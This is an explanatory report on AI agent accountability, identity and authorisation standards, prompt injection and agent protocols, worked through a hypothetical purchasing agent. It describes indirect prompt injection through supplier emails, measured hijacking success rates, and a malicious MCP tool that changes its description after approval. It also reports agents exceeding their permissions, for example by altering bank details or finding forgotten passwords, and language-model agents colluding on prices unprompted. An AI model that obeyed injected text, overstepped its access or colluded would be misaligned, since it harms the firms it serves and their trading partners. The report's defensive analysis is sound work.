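The rates may well differ for purchasing, and 52 cases is a small sample. A monitor built on the same model as the agent might also accept the same bad argument. Still, the example shows that having a human in the loop is not automatically safer, and a company should have to measure both arrangements before claiming that it is.

None of these replies addresses the complaint about blame. A standard could do so by counting someone as an overseer only if they have enough time per decision, the relevant information, the authority to reject an action without penalty, and a measured detection rate. If the furniture maker could not show that its manager met these conditions, its records should describe the agent as acting without human approval, even if the manager pressed a button to approve the action.

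### Who is responsible for what

Several parties contribute to each order the purchasing agent places. IMDA's account includes model developers, platform and tool suppliers, companies that build the finished system, the organisation that deploys it, and its users. A company can have more than one role. If the furniture maker built its own agent from a rented model, it would be both builder and deployer.

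A sensible division makes each party responsible for what it can control:

| Party | What it controls | A failure it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and the account of its limits | It knew that the model invents delivery dates and told nobody |
| Agent builder | The scaffold, the tools and the approval screen | The screen hides the quotes that the agent rejected |
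| Deploying organisation | The agent's purpose and permissions, and its overseers' workload | It gives one manager 300 approvals a day |
| User | The goal, the instructions and individual approvals | The user approves an order clearly marked as a duplicate |

Failures often have more than one cause. The model might invent a delivery date, the scaffold might drop the email that contradicted it, and the manager might approve the order without checking. Dividing the loss in proportion to each party's contribution would require evidence about each step, which the furniture maker may not have. The builder usually has the best records of the scaffold, and the model developer knows the model best, so the party that has to prove its case often has the least information.

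Outsiders need a simpler rule for who is responsible, because a hinge supplier that receives a false promise from the agent cannot be expected to investigate the scaffold. IMDA holds that organisations remain accountable for the actions of the agents they deploy. Those organisations can then try to recover their losses from their own suppliers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal took a similar view of a much simpler system, an Air Canada website chatbot that had given a customer wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

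Contracts determine much of what happens between the companies. IMDA advises deployers to settle duties on security, performance and data protection in writing, and to ask for features such as a log of every tool call. A bank can negotiate such terms, but the furniture maker will probably have to accept the standard ones, which may exclude liability for most losses. In that case, IMDA advises using a different product or giving the agent less to do, for example by keeping sensitive data away from it.

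Organisations also have to assign responsibility to particular people. PwC Singapore divides it among four roles for a group of agents that drafts sections of internal reports. The use case owner is accountable for the agents' suitability and for having human oversight in place, a risk team advises on controls, and the development team maintains the agents and manages model updates. Staff check and approve the drafts they use.

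The furniture maker may have only the purchasing manager and an outside IT contractor to fill those roles. It can still write down which of them may raise the spending limit, who reads the alerts when the manager is on holiday, and who decides whether to keep using the agent after a bad order. A director should make that last decision, because the manager may be reluctant to report mistakes he or she approved.

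## Identity, permission and hostile instructions

The furniture maker can decide that only its purchasing manager may raise the agent's spending limit, but its ordering software can enforce that rule only if it can distinguish the manager from the agent. Similarly, when the hinge supplier receives an online order, it cannot tell whether a person, an agent or an impostor sent it.

Security engineers divide the problem into four parts:

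- Identification establishes which agent this is. The furniture maker might register its agent as "purchasing-01" and record who owns it and which model it runs on.
- Authentication is the proof of that identity. A person might use a password, while an agent usually has a cryptographic key, a secret number that lets it sign messages in a way others can verify.
- Authorisation determines what the agent may do, such as placing orders of up to €5,000.
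- Delegation establishes on whose behalf the agent acts, in this case the purchasing manager's.

An agent can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, the supplier might be certain that purchasing-01 sent an order but not know whether the furniture maker allowed the agent to spend €4,000.

### One order, from the manager to the supplier

In a well-designed system, an order for €900 worth of hinges might go like this:

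1. The manager signs in and gives purchasing-01 authority to buy hinges from any of three suppliers, for up to €1,000 in total, until the 20th.
2. The company's authorisation server, the program that issues permissions, records the grant and the manager's name.
3. Three days later the agent has compared the quotes and chosen a supplier. The scaffold proves the agent's identity to the server with a key that the model never sees.
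4. The server checks the grant and issues an access token, which is a signed digital pass. The token names both the agent and the manager, permits one order of up to €900 from this supplier, and expires in ten minutes.
5. The scaffold sends the order with the token. It also signs the request with the agent's key, to show that the sender did not steal the token.
6. The supplier's system checks the server's signature, the expiry time, the amount, its own name on the token and the agent's signature. If everything matches, it accepts the order.

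The supplier has to trust the furniture maker's server and have a reliable way to recognise its signature, but it doesn't have to trust the agent or know how it works. Two companies can arrange this when they open an account with each other. The last step is the hardest to standardise because a firm that the agent has just found on the web has no such arrangement. The checks also don't establish whether the agent has chosen hinges that fit the cupboards.

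### If the agent uses the manager's password

Giving the agent the manager's password would be quicker. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article dated 27 August 2026, warns that people already routinely give agents the passwords to their personal and work accounts.

The supplier then sees an order from the manager, as does anyone who reads the company's own log. If the order is wrong, nobody can tell from the log who placed it. NIST considers this a particular problem in financial transactions and the sharing of health information, which need non-repudiation, or proof strong enough that a person cannot later deny having authorised something.

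The €5,000 limit also no longer applies, because the manager's account can approve larger orders. An agent that signs in as the manager can propose a €40,000 order and then approve it. The company cannot cut off the agent without changing the manager's password. The password may also end up in the agent's saved notes, where other people or programs can read it.

Giving an agent another program's account is not much better. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that, rushing to launch a procurement agent, gives it an existing software account with broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that break company policy and contracts renewed at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details while "fixing" data, and the finance system has approved the changes automatically.

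An access check would have found nothing wrong, because the account had permission for all of this. A separate identity for the agent would have made the cause easier to trace, but the bank details would still have changed if that identity had the same permissions as the account.

### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access that the task requires. The purchasing agent must be able to place orders but not edit bank details. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, because nobody knows in advance which tools a job will need. The company can either grant access to everything the agent might need or start with narrow access and extend it on request.

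SpruceID, a company that sells digital identity software, recommended the second approach in its comments to NIST. An agent that needs wider permission should send a structured, self-contained request to a human approver or another authorised agent. For example, purchasing-01 might ask to add a fourth supplier because its quote is €80 lower and it can deliver on the 18th. The manager could judge that in a minute. A second agent is a riskier approver because a false statement in the fourth supplier's email could mislead both agents.

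A program presents a credential to prove its identity or permission, and a short-lived credential limits how long a mistake or theft can cause harm. If a company replaces a key every 90 days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief can use it for 45 days on average. With a token that expires after ten minutes, the average is five minutes.

Theft is a realistic concern because, as NIST notes, people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, documents and logs. Many are bearer tokens, which anyone holding them can use. The extra signature in step 5 stops a thief who has only the token from using it, because the thief cannot produce the signature. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

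Short token lifetimes make the agent dependent on the authorisation server. If the server fails for an hour, the agent cannot order anything for that hour. Short lifetimes also give little protection if the thief steals the agent's own key, because the thief can use it to obtain new tokens until the company cancels it. The company therefore has to protect that key much more carefully than any single token.

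### Passing authority from one agent to another

Suppose purchasing-01 delegates finding suppliers to a second agent and placing orders to a third. The search agent needs permission only to request quotes. The ordering agent needs permission to buy from one supplier, for one amount, before the manager's grant expires. In general, if an agent with a set of permissions P delegates a task to another agent that needs a set R, the other agent should receive only the overlap, P ∩ R. Engineers call this "attenuation".

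The rule works well for types of action but not for money. An agent with a €5,000 budget could pass a €5,000 limit to each of three other agents. None of them would exceed the first agent's authority, yet together they could spend €15,000. The company can divide the budget among them, but then an agent with €1,000 left cannot place a €1,200 order even if another agent has €2,000 to spare. Alternatively, a central server can keep one running total, but then every order depends on that server.

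Each token should also name every party in the chain. If the third agent's token names only that agent, the supplier and the auditors cannot trace the order back to the manager. Withdrawing a grant also has to end the access of every agent further down the chain. Short-lived tokens make this easier. If the manager withdraws the grant on the second day, the server stops issuing tokens and the last ones expire within ten minutes, so nobody has to find the other agents first.

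The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), an industry paper, sets similar aims. Organisations should be able to isolate a compromised agent and revoke its access "within operational limits", and audit trails should tie each action to an agent's identity. A standard would have to define those limits in numbers. An hour's delay may be acceptable for an agent that can spend €1,000 a day, but an agent that sends email could write to every supplier in that time.

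### NIST's concept paper

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for them. In February 2026 it issued a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The draft contains no requirements, and the NCCoE asked for comments on what the project should cover.

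Booth and colleagues list five areas of interest:

- Identification, so that access systems can distinguish agents from people.
- Authorisation, including how to grant rights to agents and enforce them.
- Delegation, by linking each agent to a particular user.
- Logging, by linking each action to the agent that took it.
- Data flows, by recording where prompts and other inputs came from.

The last area, tracking where requests originate, is the least familiar and perhaps the most useful. An ordinary access control checks only who is making a request. Software that also tracks the request's origin can detect that a request to add a new supplier came from an unsolicited email, and either refuse it or send it to the manager.

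The project would cover agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can control both the agents and the systems they use. It would leave agents from untrusted outside sources to possible later work. In the hinge order, the project would cover the manager's grant and the company's own server, but probably not the supplier's check. This is a sensible place to start, because a company can improve its own systems without anyone else's agreement. But the supplier's side needs a common standard more, since the two companies did not choose their software together.

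Most of the standards under consideration are older than today's agents. OAuth lets a user give a program limited access without handing over a password, and OpenID Connect adds proof of who signed in. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities. SCIM creates, updates and removes accounts across several systems, and Next Generation Access Control expresses detailed rules about who may use what. The exception is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a recent method for connecting AI models to tools, which relies on OAuth for permission.

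The paper also covers open questions, including how to apply least privilege when an agent's actions are not fully predictable and how an agent might convey the intent behind an action. A third is whether someone allowed to see individual records should also see what an agent produces by combining them. For example, a clerk at the furniture maker may be allowed to see individual prices and orders, but an agent that adds up two years of them could reveal how heavily the company depends on one supplier.

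NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's conference talk on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The entry still described the demonstration project as planned. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the responses and invites further comments on a rolling basis. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) The final product would be a practice guide with an example system that the furniture maker's IT contractor could copy, but it would not give an auditor requirements to certify against.

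### NIST's August and October articles

NIST's August article draws on those comments and discusses five bad habits: sharing passwords, using long-lived keys, granting overly broad access, running agents under a user's own account, and asking people for too many approvals.

Broad access is more dangerous with agents than with employees because agents try many routes to a goal. An employee might go ten years without using their permission to delete the supplier database, whereas an agent with the same permission might delete the database while trying to remove duplicate entries. NIST adds that even an agent with strict limits may find a forgotten password or a software flaw that gives it more access. The effectiveness of those limits therefore depends on the security of the systems around the agent.

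An agent that runs on the manager's computer under the manager's account can open whatever the manager can open. The article recommends putting such an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can run programs without reaching the rest of the computer. The sandbox makes the agent less convenient, because someone must decide which files it can open.

The article compares excessive approval requests to a known attack on sign-in systems, in which a criminal with a stolen password sends one confirmation request after another until the tired user accepts. It suggests that a person instead approve a "flight plan" before the agent starts. The manager might approve a plan to ask three named suppliers for quotes and order from the cheapest that can deliver by the 20th. Software would then block an order to a fourth supplier without asking the manager. If all three were out of stock, the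 agent would have to return to the manager for a new plan.

Agents can also use an MCP function to ask people for information. A question about delivery dates is harmless, but an agent could use the same function to ask for a password. According to NIST, the protocol includes a warning against such requests. The furniture maker would do better to have the scaffold block them than to rely on the warning.

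The article's main argument is that secure agents will depend on existing identity practices. This is true for most of the five habits, which companies can correct now with published standards. A second article, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October. Both appeared on a NIST blog, so they have less weight than a NIST guideline and no company can conform to them.

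### What the IETF, the OpenID Foundation and the FIDO Alliance are writing

The IETF maintains OAuth and most of its extensions. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit, writes standards for signing in and for exchanging decisions about access. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, develops standards for passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys on a user's device.

| Work | Body | Use for the purchasing agent | Stage |
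|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | IETF | A limited token replaces the manager's password | Published in 2012 |
| OAuth 2.1 | IETF | Combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice | Draft in February 2026 |
| Demonstrated Proof of Possession | IETF | A stolen token is useless without the agent's key | Published in 2023 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | IETF | A permission can specify "hinges, up to €900" | Published in 2023 |
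| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments | IETF | The agent can prove its identity across several systems | Emerging in August 2026 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | IETF | The company's sign-in service can support access to another firm's service | Emerging in August 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens | IETF | The original limits travel with a request from agent to agent | In development in August 2026 |
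| Authorization API (AuthZEN) | OpenID Foundation | The ordering tool can ask a central service whether an order is allowed | Published specification |
| Authenticators for agents | FIDO Alliance | An agent can prove which person it acts for | Early phase in August 2026 |

The published documents are enough for most of the hinge order within the furniture maker's own systems. The unfinished ones mainly concern requests that pass through several agents or companies. IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, and they can change a great deal, so a supplier that builds on one may have to rebuild later.

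The OpenID Foundation (2026), answering NIST's request for information on agent security, wrote that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. That caution applies to the table. A standard for permissions as precise as "hinges, up to €900" has existed since 2023, but it helps only if the supplier's software supports it.

FIDO's work addresses consumers, whose agents are harder to identify. A company can register its own agents, but a shop knows nothing about an agent that a customer has installed, and may mistake it for the customer if it has the customer's password. Andrew Shikiar, who leads the FIDO Alliance, set out three requirements in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). An agent needs a verifiable identity that shows who deployed it. Each transaction needs clear limits set by a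 person. Every action must be traceable to a person who can withdraw the agent's authority at any time.

The members of Shikiar's organisation have a commercial interest in such standards, but the requirements are sound and closely match the token in the hinge order. Shikiar also argues that the requirements would let a bank or shop tell a legitimate purchase by an agent from a malicious one. They would help it detect an order from an impostor, but not one from a genuine agent that someone had misled.

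### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent serves someone other than its user. It works because a language model receives a manager's goal, the company's rules and a supplier's email as text in the same input, and it has learned to follow instructions in text. Developers can mark the email as outside material and train the model not to obey it, but nothing in the model's design makes it impossible for the model to do so.

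In direct prompt injection, an attacker types the instructions into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a document or an email. Indirect injection is the greater risk to the purchasing agent, because its job includes reading emails from strangers. A dishonest supplier could include instructions for the agent with its quote. If the attack succeeds, the agent might favour that supplier or reveal its competitors' prices.

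Valid credentials do not prevent this, because authentication shows who sent a request but not whose wishes it serves. Suppose the misled agent orders €900 worth of poor hinges from the dishonest supplier, which is one of the three on the manager's list. The agent's key is genuine, the server issues a genuine token, and the amount is within the grant, so every check succeeds. Computer scientists call a program that is tricked into misusing its own authority a "confused deputy", a term they used decades before language models existed.

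SpruceID compares prompt injection with a presentation attack on a biometric system, such as holding a photograph in front of a face scanner. The comparison is helpful because both attacks deceive the part of the system that interprets the outside world, rather than breaking its access controls. But a scanner can check for signs of a living face, such as movement or depth, whereas honest and dishonest emails are both just text, and an honest supplier also gives the buyer instructions, such as "please order by Friday".

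### How often attacks succeed

NIST's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) tested how vulnerable agents are to hijacking in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent does ordinary jobs with tools such as email and a calendar. Some of the material the agent reads contains hostile instructions, and an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

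The institute tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. In a further comparison, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

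A supplier of agents could therefore have advertised a failure rate of 11% for a product that failed 81% of the time against a determined attacker. A standard test with a fixed, public list of attacks would encourage such misleading figures, just as published trial jobs would. For a test to be useful, testers must be able to adapt their attacks and must report how many attempts they made.

Later models resist attacks much better. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 about 5% of the time on the first attempt, but about a third of the time within ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 40% of the time, so repeated attempts helped the attacker nearly as much as chance would predict. That model is a year old, and current ones may do better. But the attacker chooses the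 number of attempts, and sending another email takes almost no effort.

### What official documents ask for

In its January request for information on agent security, NIST distinguished three risks: hostile material that an agent reads, models that someone has tampered with, and models that do harm without any attacker. NIST intends to use the answers to inform guidelines, but so far the most visible result is the comments themselves. The two questions about prompt injection in the concept paper on identity are more practical. They concern what helps to prevent it and what limits the damage afterwards. The second is more promising for a standard because limiting damage does not depend on perfect prevention.

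NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for US government computer systems, by writing overlays, which select controls from the catalogue and adjust them for one kind of system. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, NIST is developing overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. The catalogue includes a control for least privilege, and an overlay could specify that an agent that reads outside email should not be able to change payment details. US federal agencies already use the catalogue, so they could add an overlay to their existing checks without learning a new framework.

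prEN 18282 is the draft European cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems under the AI Act. Article 15 of the Act requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article mentions inputs designed to make a model produce errors, which would include a hidden sentence in a job application that tells a recruitment agent to rank the applicant first.

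According to Nannini and colleagues, an earlier draft gave the example of an email agent that may only read messages. If the final text keeps this example and the European Commission cites the text, providers of high-risk agents will have a strong reason to apply least privilege to each tool. Least privilege would not protect the recruitment agent's rankings, however, because the agent needs no extra permission to rank the wrong person first.

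### Limits on permission or resistance in the model

Many security specialists think limits on what an agent may do matter more than training the model to resist attacks. They assume that some attacks will succeed and consider how much damage those attacks could do.

If the furniture maker receives 200 hostile emails a year and its agent resists 99% of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If the agent resists 99.9%, the chance is still about 18%. If each successful attack costs at most €5,000, the ordering tool's limit, then at 99% resistance the company can expect two successful attacks a year and a loss of up to €10,000.

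The company could reduce that loss to €1,000 by making the agent ten times more resistant or by lowering the limit to €500. Lowering the limit is much more certain to work because it does not depend on the model. The resistance figure is based on past attacks, and a cleverer attacker can quickly make it useless, as the jump from 11% to 81% showed. The specialists are therefore right about any harm that a fixed limit can prevent.

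Limits make the agent less useful, though. The furniture maker places 2,500 orders a year. If 50 of them exceed €5,000 and 800 exceed €500, lowering the approval limit from €5,000 to €500 adds 750 approvals. At five minutes each, that is more than 60 hours of the manager's time. A list of approved suppliers stops the agent from ordering from a fraudulent firm it found on the web, but also from an honest one that sells the same hinges for less.

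*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) measured how many tasks an agent fails to complete because of a defence called CaMeL. One model, which sees only the user's request, writes a program for the job. A second model reads outside material but cannot call any tools. Other software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the data against a policy before any action. Hostile text can still corrupt a value, such as a price, but it cannot add a new step to the program. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

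A loss of seven percentage points is acceptable for an agent that handles payments. The loss could be larger for open-ended work, where the agent has to read something before it can know what to do next. If an email tells the purchasing agent that the usual hinge is out of production and recommends a substitute, following that advice is sensible when the supplier is honest and harmful when it is not. A system that forbids outside text from influencing the plan would stop the agent from following the advice in either case.

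The model's ability to resist hostile instructions matters most when the agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions, such as by choosing the worse of two approved suppliers or mentioning a competitor's price in a permitted email. A fixed form for requesting quotes would prevent some of these harms. The company depends on the model's judgement to prevent the rest, which is a reason to test that judgement against attackers who adapt and to deny the agent access to confidential prices while it writes to suppliers.

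## Common protocols and groups of agents

The purchasing agent requests quotes from suppliers by email, and its model has to interpret each reply. If a supplier also has an agent, the two agents can exchange structured messages with separate fields for price, quantity and delivery date, but only if both follow the same protocol.

A protocol for agents usually specifies the format of messages and tool calls, how an agent describes its abilities, and where other agents find that description. It doesn't determine whether an action is wise, permitted or safe. A furniture maker's agent could follow the protocol and still order the wrong hinges or place an order that nobody at the company approved.

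The two main protocols for AI agents are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to its tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other, including agents from different companies.

### One quote and one payment

Suppose the furniture maker and a hinge supplier both use A2A, and the furniture maker's payment tool uses MCP. With the current versions, a purchase might go like this:

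1. The scaffold fetches the supplier's agent card from a fixed address on the supplier's website. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes the card as a structured description of what an agent can do and how to reach it.
2. The scaffold checks the card's cryptographic signature, an option that A2A added in March 2026.
3. The purchasing agent asks for a price on 2,000 hinges, delivered by the 20th. The supplier's agent opens a task and marks it "submitted" or "working". It could also reject the task or ask the buyer to sign in.
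4. The scaffold checks the task's status until it changes to "completed", and a quote for €900 arrives.
5. The model compares the quote with others and chooses this supplier. Neither protocol plays any part in the choice.
6. The scaffold calls the payment tool through MCP. The call contains the tool's name and its arguments, here the supplier, the amount and an order number.
7. The tool replies that it needs a confirmation. The scaffold asks the manager, then sends the original call again with the answer attached, a method that Model Context Protocol (2026) introduced in July.
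8. The tool pays the supplier and returns a receipt.

The signature on the card shows who published it, but not whether the firm delivers on time. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that A2A also does not describe what the supplier's agent does internally. That agent may look up a price list or ask a third company's agent, and the furniture maker would receive the same kind of message either way.

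The confirmation in step 7 has a similar weakness. A badly written scaffold could fill in "yes" without asking the manager, and the payment tool would receive a valid answer.

If the connection fails before a payment receipt arrives, the scaffold may send the call again and pay twice. In its May 2026 review of such gaps, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) noted that MCP does not itself ensure that a repeated call has the same effect as a single one. The payment tool's developer can prevent double payment by making the tool refuse a second payment with the same order number, but the protocol does not require this.

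The July version makes some outside checks easier by putting the tool's name in the message header, where a company's gateway (a program that filters traffic) can read it without opening the message. The furniture maker could use this to block every call to a tool that changes bank details. The tool's name does not include the amount, so the €5,000 limit needs a separate check.

A tool can also change after a user has approved it. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. The July version tightens the rules on sign-in and permissions, but its announcement doesn't mention any requirement to ask users again when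 a tool's description changes.

### Who governs MCP and A2A

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. In December 2025 it gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Model Context Protocol (2025) presented the move as a way to keep MCP neutral between vendors. Anthropic said the way the project makes decisions did not change.

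Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a neutral home in the Linux Foundation, but one of its inventors can still block any change. Under its governance rules, individuals, not companies, hold seats. Core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals, and either of the two lead maintainers can veto any decision. One lead maintainer, David Soria Parra, co-invented MCP at Anthropic. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, and both two-thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation's legal entity must approve them.

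Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later. IBM merged its own rival protocol into A2A that August. A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, so both protocols now have the same host. Before that, a steering committee of eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and SAP, governed A2A, according to the Lossless Group. A firm the size of the furniture maker can suggest changes to either protocol but is unlikely to get a vote on them.

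### How these specifications differ from formal standards

ISO gives countries 12 weeks to vote on a draft. MCP's maintainers can approve a change at a fortnightly meeting, and even amendments to the governance rules need only a five-day comment period. This speed has clear benefits. Programmers tested the July version before its release, anyone can read it for free, and it corrected a design that had made large services hard to run. Monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits rose from 97 million in December 2025 to almost half a billion in July 2026. Some of those downloads are automated, so the figures don't measure the number of users, but few formal standards spread so quickly.

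The same speed creates work for buyers and assessors. The July version removed the opening exchange that started an MCP session, so developers who relied on sessions have to rewrite part of their software. Features the project plans to retire will keep working for at least twelve months. A contract that requires only "MCP support" could therefore mean different things in March and September, and a test report should identify the version by its date.

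Conforming to MCP also guarantees less than a buyer might expect. The NSA points out that authorisation is optional in MCP and that many products omit authentication entirely. A payment tool could follow the specification and still accept calls from anyone who can reach it. A certification scheme for a formal standard can specify which optional parts a product must include, but MCP buyers have to specify these themselves.

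An industry specification can still become a formal standard later, through JTC 1's procedure for outside specifications.

### Work at the W3C and the IETF

In 2025, the W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group presented slides describing service agents, which work for other agents, and search agents, which keep directories of agents and their abilities. A directory would help the purchasing agent find a supplier whose web address it does not have. The slides also outline an identity module that lets any two agents identify each other and establish trust. Anyone can join a W3C community group, and its reports are not W3C standards.

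*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) explains that the IETF has chartered groups on two narrower problems. AI Preferences is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, for example in training, but it will not enforce those preferences. Web Bot Auth is developing a way for automated programs to prove their identity cryptographically to the websites they visit. The hinge supplier's website could use this proof to distinguish the furniture maker's agent from an unknown program copying its price list.

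Broader designs for connecting agents are at an earlier stage. *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration Infrastructure Architecture* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the network itself should help agents work together securely. Engineers at ZTE and China Unicom propose a framework for gateways between agents in the IETF draft *Agent Gateway Intercommunication Framework* (2026). Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and most drafts never become standards. The proposal by Li and colleagues was due to expire on 23 November 2026 unless they renewed it.

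### China's seven documents on agent interconnection

On 26 June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China announced seven national documents on how agents connect, numbered GB/Z 185.1 to 185.7. The "Z" marks them as guidance, so companies do not have to follow them. The most detailed official account in English is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026).

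| Part | Subject | Use in the hinge purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General architecture | Separates users, agents, identity services, connection services and tools |
| 2 | Identity code | Gives the purchasing agent a unique code |
| 3 | Identity management | Covers the agent's registration, credentials and suspension |
| 4 | Agent description | Sets out what the supplier's agent can do |
| 5 | Agent discovery | Lets the purchasing agent find that supplier |
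| 6 | Agent interaction | Covers exchanges in pairs, in groups or in a mixture of both |
| 7 | Tool invocation | Sets the process and data format for calling the payment tool |

Parts 4 to 6 cover much the same ground as A2A, and Part 7 much the same as MCP. The main difference is the system of identity codes. A registration service checks each agent, opens an account for it and issues it a unique code. Two agents must then prove their identities to each other before any exchange. Under A2A, a supplier can publish an agent card without registering with anyone.

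A unique code would help the furniture maker trace a bad quote to the company behind it. The code would be less useful for assurance if it stayed the same when the supplier replaced the agent's model.

More than 70 companies, universities and research institutes helped write the series, according to the newspaper 证券时报 (*Securities Times*). The drafters received over 600 public comments and built a prototype to check the main functions. More than 50 companies were running pilots by the day of the announcement. Zhu Meina, an official at China's market regulator, said that issuing guidance first leaves room for different technical approaches and for mistakes. In July the news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) reported that registrars had issued over 2,000 identity codes.

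Some of this guidance may become mandatory. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from a project that follows Chinese standards for European organisations, reports a plan to make the identity-code documents mandatory after pilots. Foreign companies might then need a Chinese code for any agent they operate in China. China has also approved a separate project to develop a mandatory security standard for agents offered to the public, according to SESEC's *SAC Approves Key Mandatory Standards involving Intelligent and Connected Vehicles*. That standard might not cover the furniture maker's agent, since it serves only the company.

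### The Chinese and American routes

Large companies do much of the drafting in both China and the United States. In China, a ministry directed the work, a state institute organised the companies, and the government will decide which parts become compulsory. In the United States, companies develop the protocols with voluntary guidelines from NIST, and which protocols survive depends largely on the market.

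A national register makes it easier to find out who owns an agent and to suspend one that causes harm. But every user then depends on the registrar's judgement and security, and a company whose code the registrar suspends may lose access to its customers. The American approach lets a new hinge supplier publish an agent card the same afternoon, though the buyer has to find out who published it. It also lets several designs compete, but some companies may choose a losing one.

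The two routes partly overlap. Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A to communicate with agents inside other apps, including Tencent's WeChat. However, the Chinese ministry argues that neither MCP nor A2A has produced a consensus or fully meets the industry's needs. Like the United States, China wants influence over international standards, and SESEC expects it to propose its protocols to ISO, the IEC and the ITU. A European supplier may have to support both sets of protocols for some time.

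### What tests of single agents miss

Suppose separate tests show that each of the furniture maker's three purchasing agents does its own part correctly 98% of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the group gets about 94% of orders right (0.98^3 ≈ 0.94). The real rate could be lower, because each test gave the agent clean input. In practice, the search agent might misread a price. The comparison agent never sees the original email, so it would have no reason to doubt the price and would have made no mistake given the input it received.

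Hostile instructions can spread in the same way. The NSA warns that agents often treat another agent's output as valid and may read it as an instruction. If the search agent copies a hidden instruction from a supplier's email into its report, the ordering agent receives it from a trusted source and may follow it.

Groups can also form feedback loops, in which each program reacts to the other's last action. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two online booksellers offering the same textbook on flies for millions of dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's set its price at about 1.27 times the first. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% every round, until it passed $23 million. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents. Testing either one against a competitor with a fixed price would not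 have revealed the problem.

Collusion is harder to detect. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language-model agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. If the agents of three hinge suppliers did this, an investigator might find no agreement in their messages, and each agent might pass a test of its own conduct.

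When a group fails, it can be unclear who is responsible. Suppose the purchasing agent orders 2,000 units and the supplier's agent takes a unit to mean a pack of ten. The companies then dispute an order of 20,000 hinges, though both have records of valid messages. An early A2A specification lists as one of its goals letting agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state. This protects the supplier's trade secrets, but it also prevents the furniture maker from seeing how the supplier's agent interpreted the order.

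### An experiment with 180 arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with groups in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four kinds of task: financial analysis, web research, office work, and planning in a game where the player makes objects from raw materials. Some agents worked alone, and others worked in groups whose members worked separately, followed a coordinator, exchanged messages as equals, or combined the last two arrangements. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and gave single agents and groups the same tools and computing budget.

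On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts at the same time, groups with a coordinator scored 80.9% higher than single agents. On the planning game, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than single agents. A good score for a single agent therefore does not show whether a group built from the same model will do better or worse. Buying hinges is more like the planning game than the financial analysis, since the company has to find suppliers before it can compare them, so splitting the purchasing agent into three could well make it less reliable.

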